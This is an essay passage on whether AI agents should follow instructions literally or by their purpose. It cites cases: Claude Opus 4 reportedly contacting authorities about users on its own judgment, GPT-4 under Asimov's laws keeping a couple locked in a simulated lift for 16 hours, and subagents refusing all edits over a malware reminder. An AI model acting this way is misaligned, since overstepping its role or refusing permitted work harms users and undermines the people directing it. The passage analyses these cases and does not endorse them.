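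Literalism can also limit how far a follower's mistakes reach. An agent that takes "delete the logs" too literally may delete the wrong logs, but it won't form a theory about what the company needs and reorganise the server to match. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities when it concluded that a user was doing something seriously immoral. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* (Nadeem, He and colleagues) suggests that this behaviour may have come from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which told the model to prefer answers that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". On a broad reading, reporting a user who fakes a clinical trial could serve that aim. The paper acknowledges that the causal link is hard to establish, but a rule phrased like that gives a follower that looks to the rule's purpose very wide room to act.

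In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that models have to follow the spirit of rules to work well, but worries about where this leads as they become more capable. He compares the danger to the one in Isaac Asimov's stories, where robots must not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 Asimov's laws and put it in charge of an imaginary lift during an epidemic. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors to protect them from the virus. It was still keeping them there after 16 imaginary hours, even though one of them was crying.

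A literalism mandate might not have freed the trapped passengers. The words "through inaction" require a robot to prevent harm, and keeping people away from a deadly virus is a fair literal application of them. A narrow list of permitted actions, such as taking passengers to the floor they ask for and opening the doors, would have helped. Literalism makes a follower safer when its instructions are narrow, but a broad instruction taken literally still gives it broad powers.

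Literal obedience also makes it easier to trace failures to bad drafting. If a follower usually guesses correctly what the author meant, a faulty sentence stays in use until a wrong guess exposes it. A literal follower exposes the fault sooner, so the author can fix it for every later case. OpenAI's listed reasons for revising the Model Spec include ambiguities that lead to different behaviour under different reasonable interpretations. A company could look for such faults by running a literal agent on a copy of its server, where deleting the wrong files does no harm.

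But the author deserves the blame only if she could have known how the follower would read her instruction. The subagents that refused all edits because of the malware reminder arguably followed it literally, and so did the main session that kept working. Likewise, the employee is responsible for the lost logs only if somebody had told her which noun the agent would apply "older than 30 days" to.
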